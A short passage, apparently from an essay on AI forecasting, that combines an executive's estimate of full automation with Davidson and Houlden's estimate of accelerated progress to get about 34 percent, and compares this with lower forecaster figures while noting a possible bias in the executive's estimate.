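Even full automation would not guarantee an acceleration. Multiplying Clark's 60 percent by Davidson and Houlden's 57 percent chance of three years of progress in one year gives about 34 percent. That is well above the 8 to 20 percent that forecasters gave in the 2025 METR forecasts, though the events don't match exactly. The combined figure also depends on the reliability of both estimates, and Clark's is the opinion of an executive at a company that is trying to build such a system.
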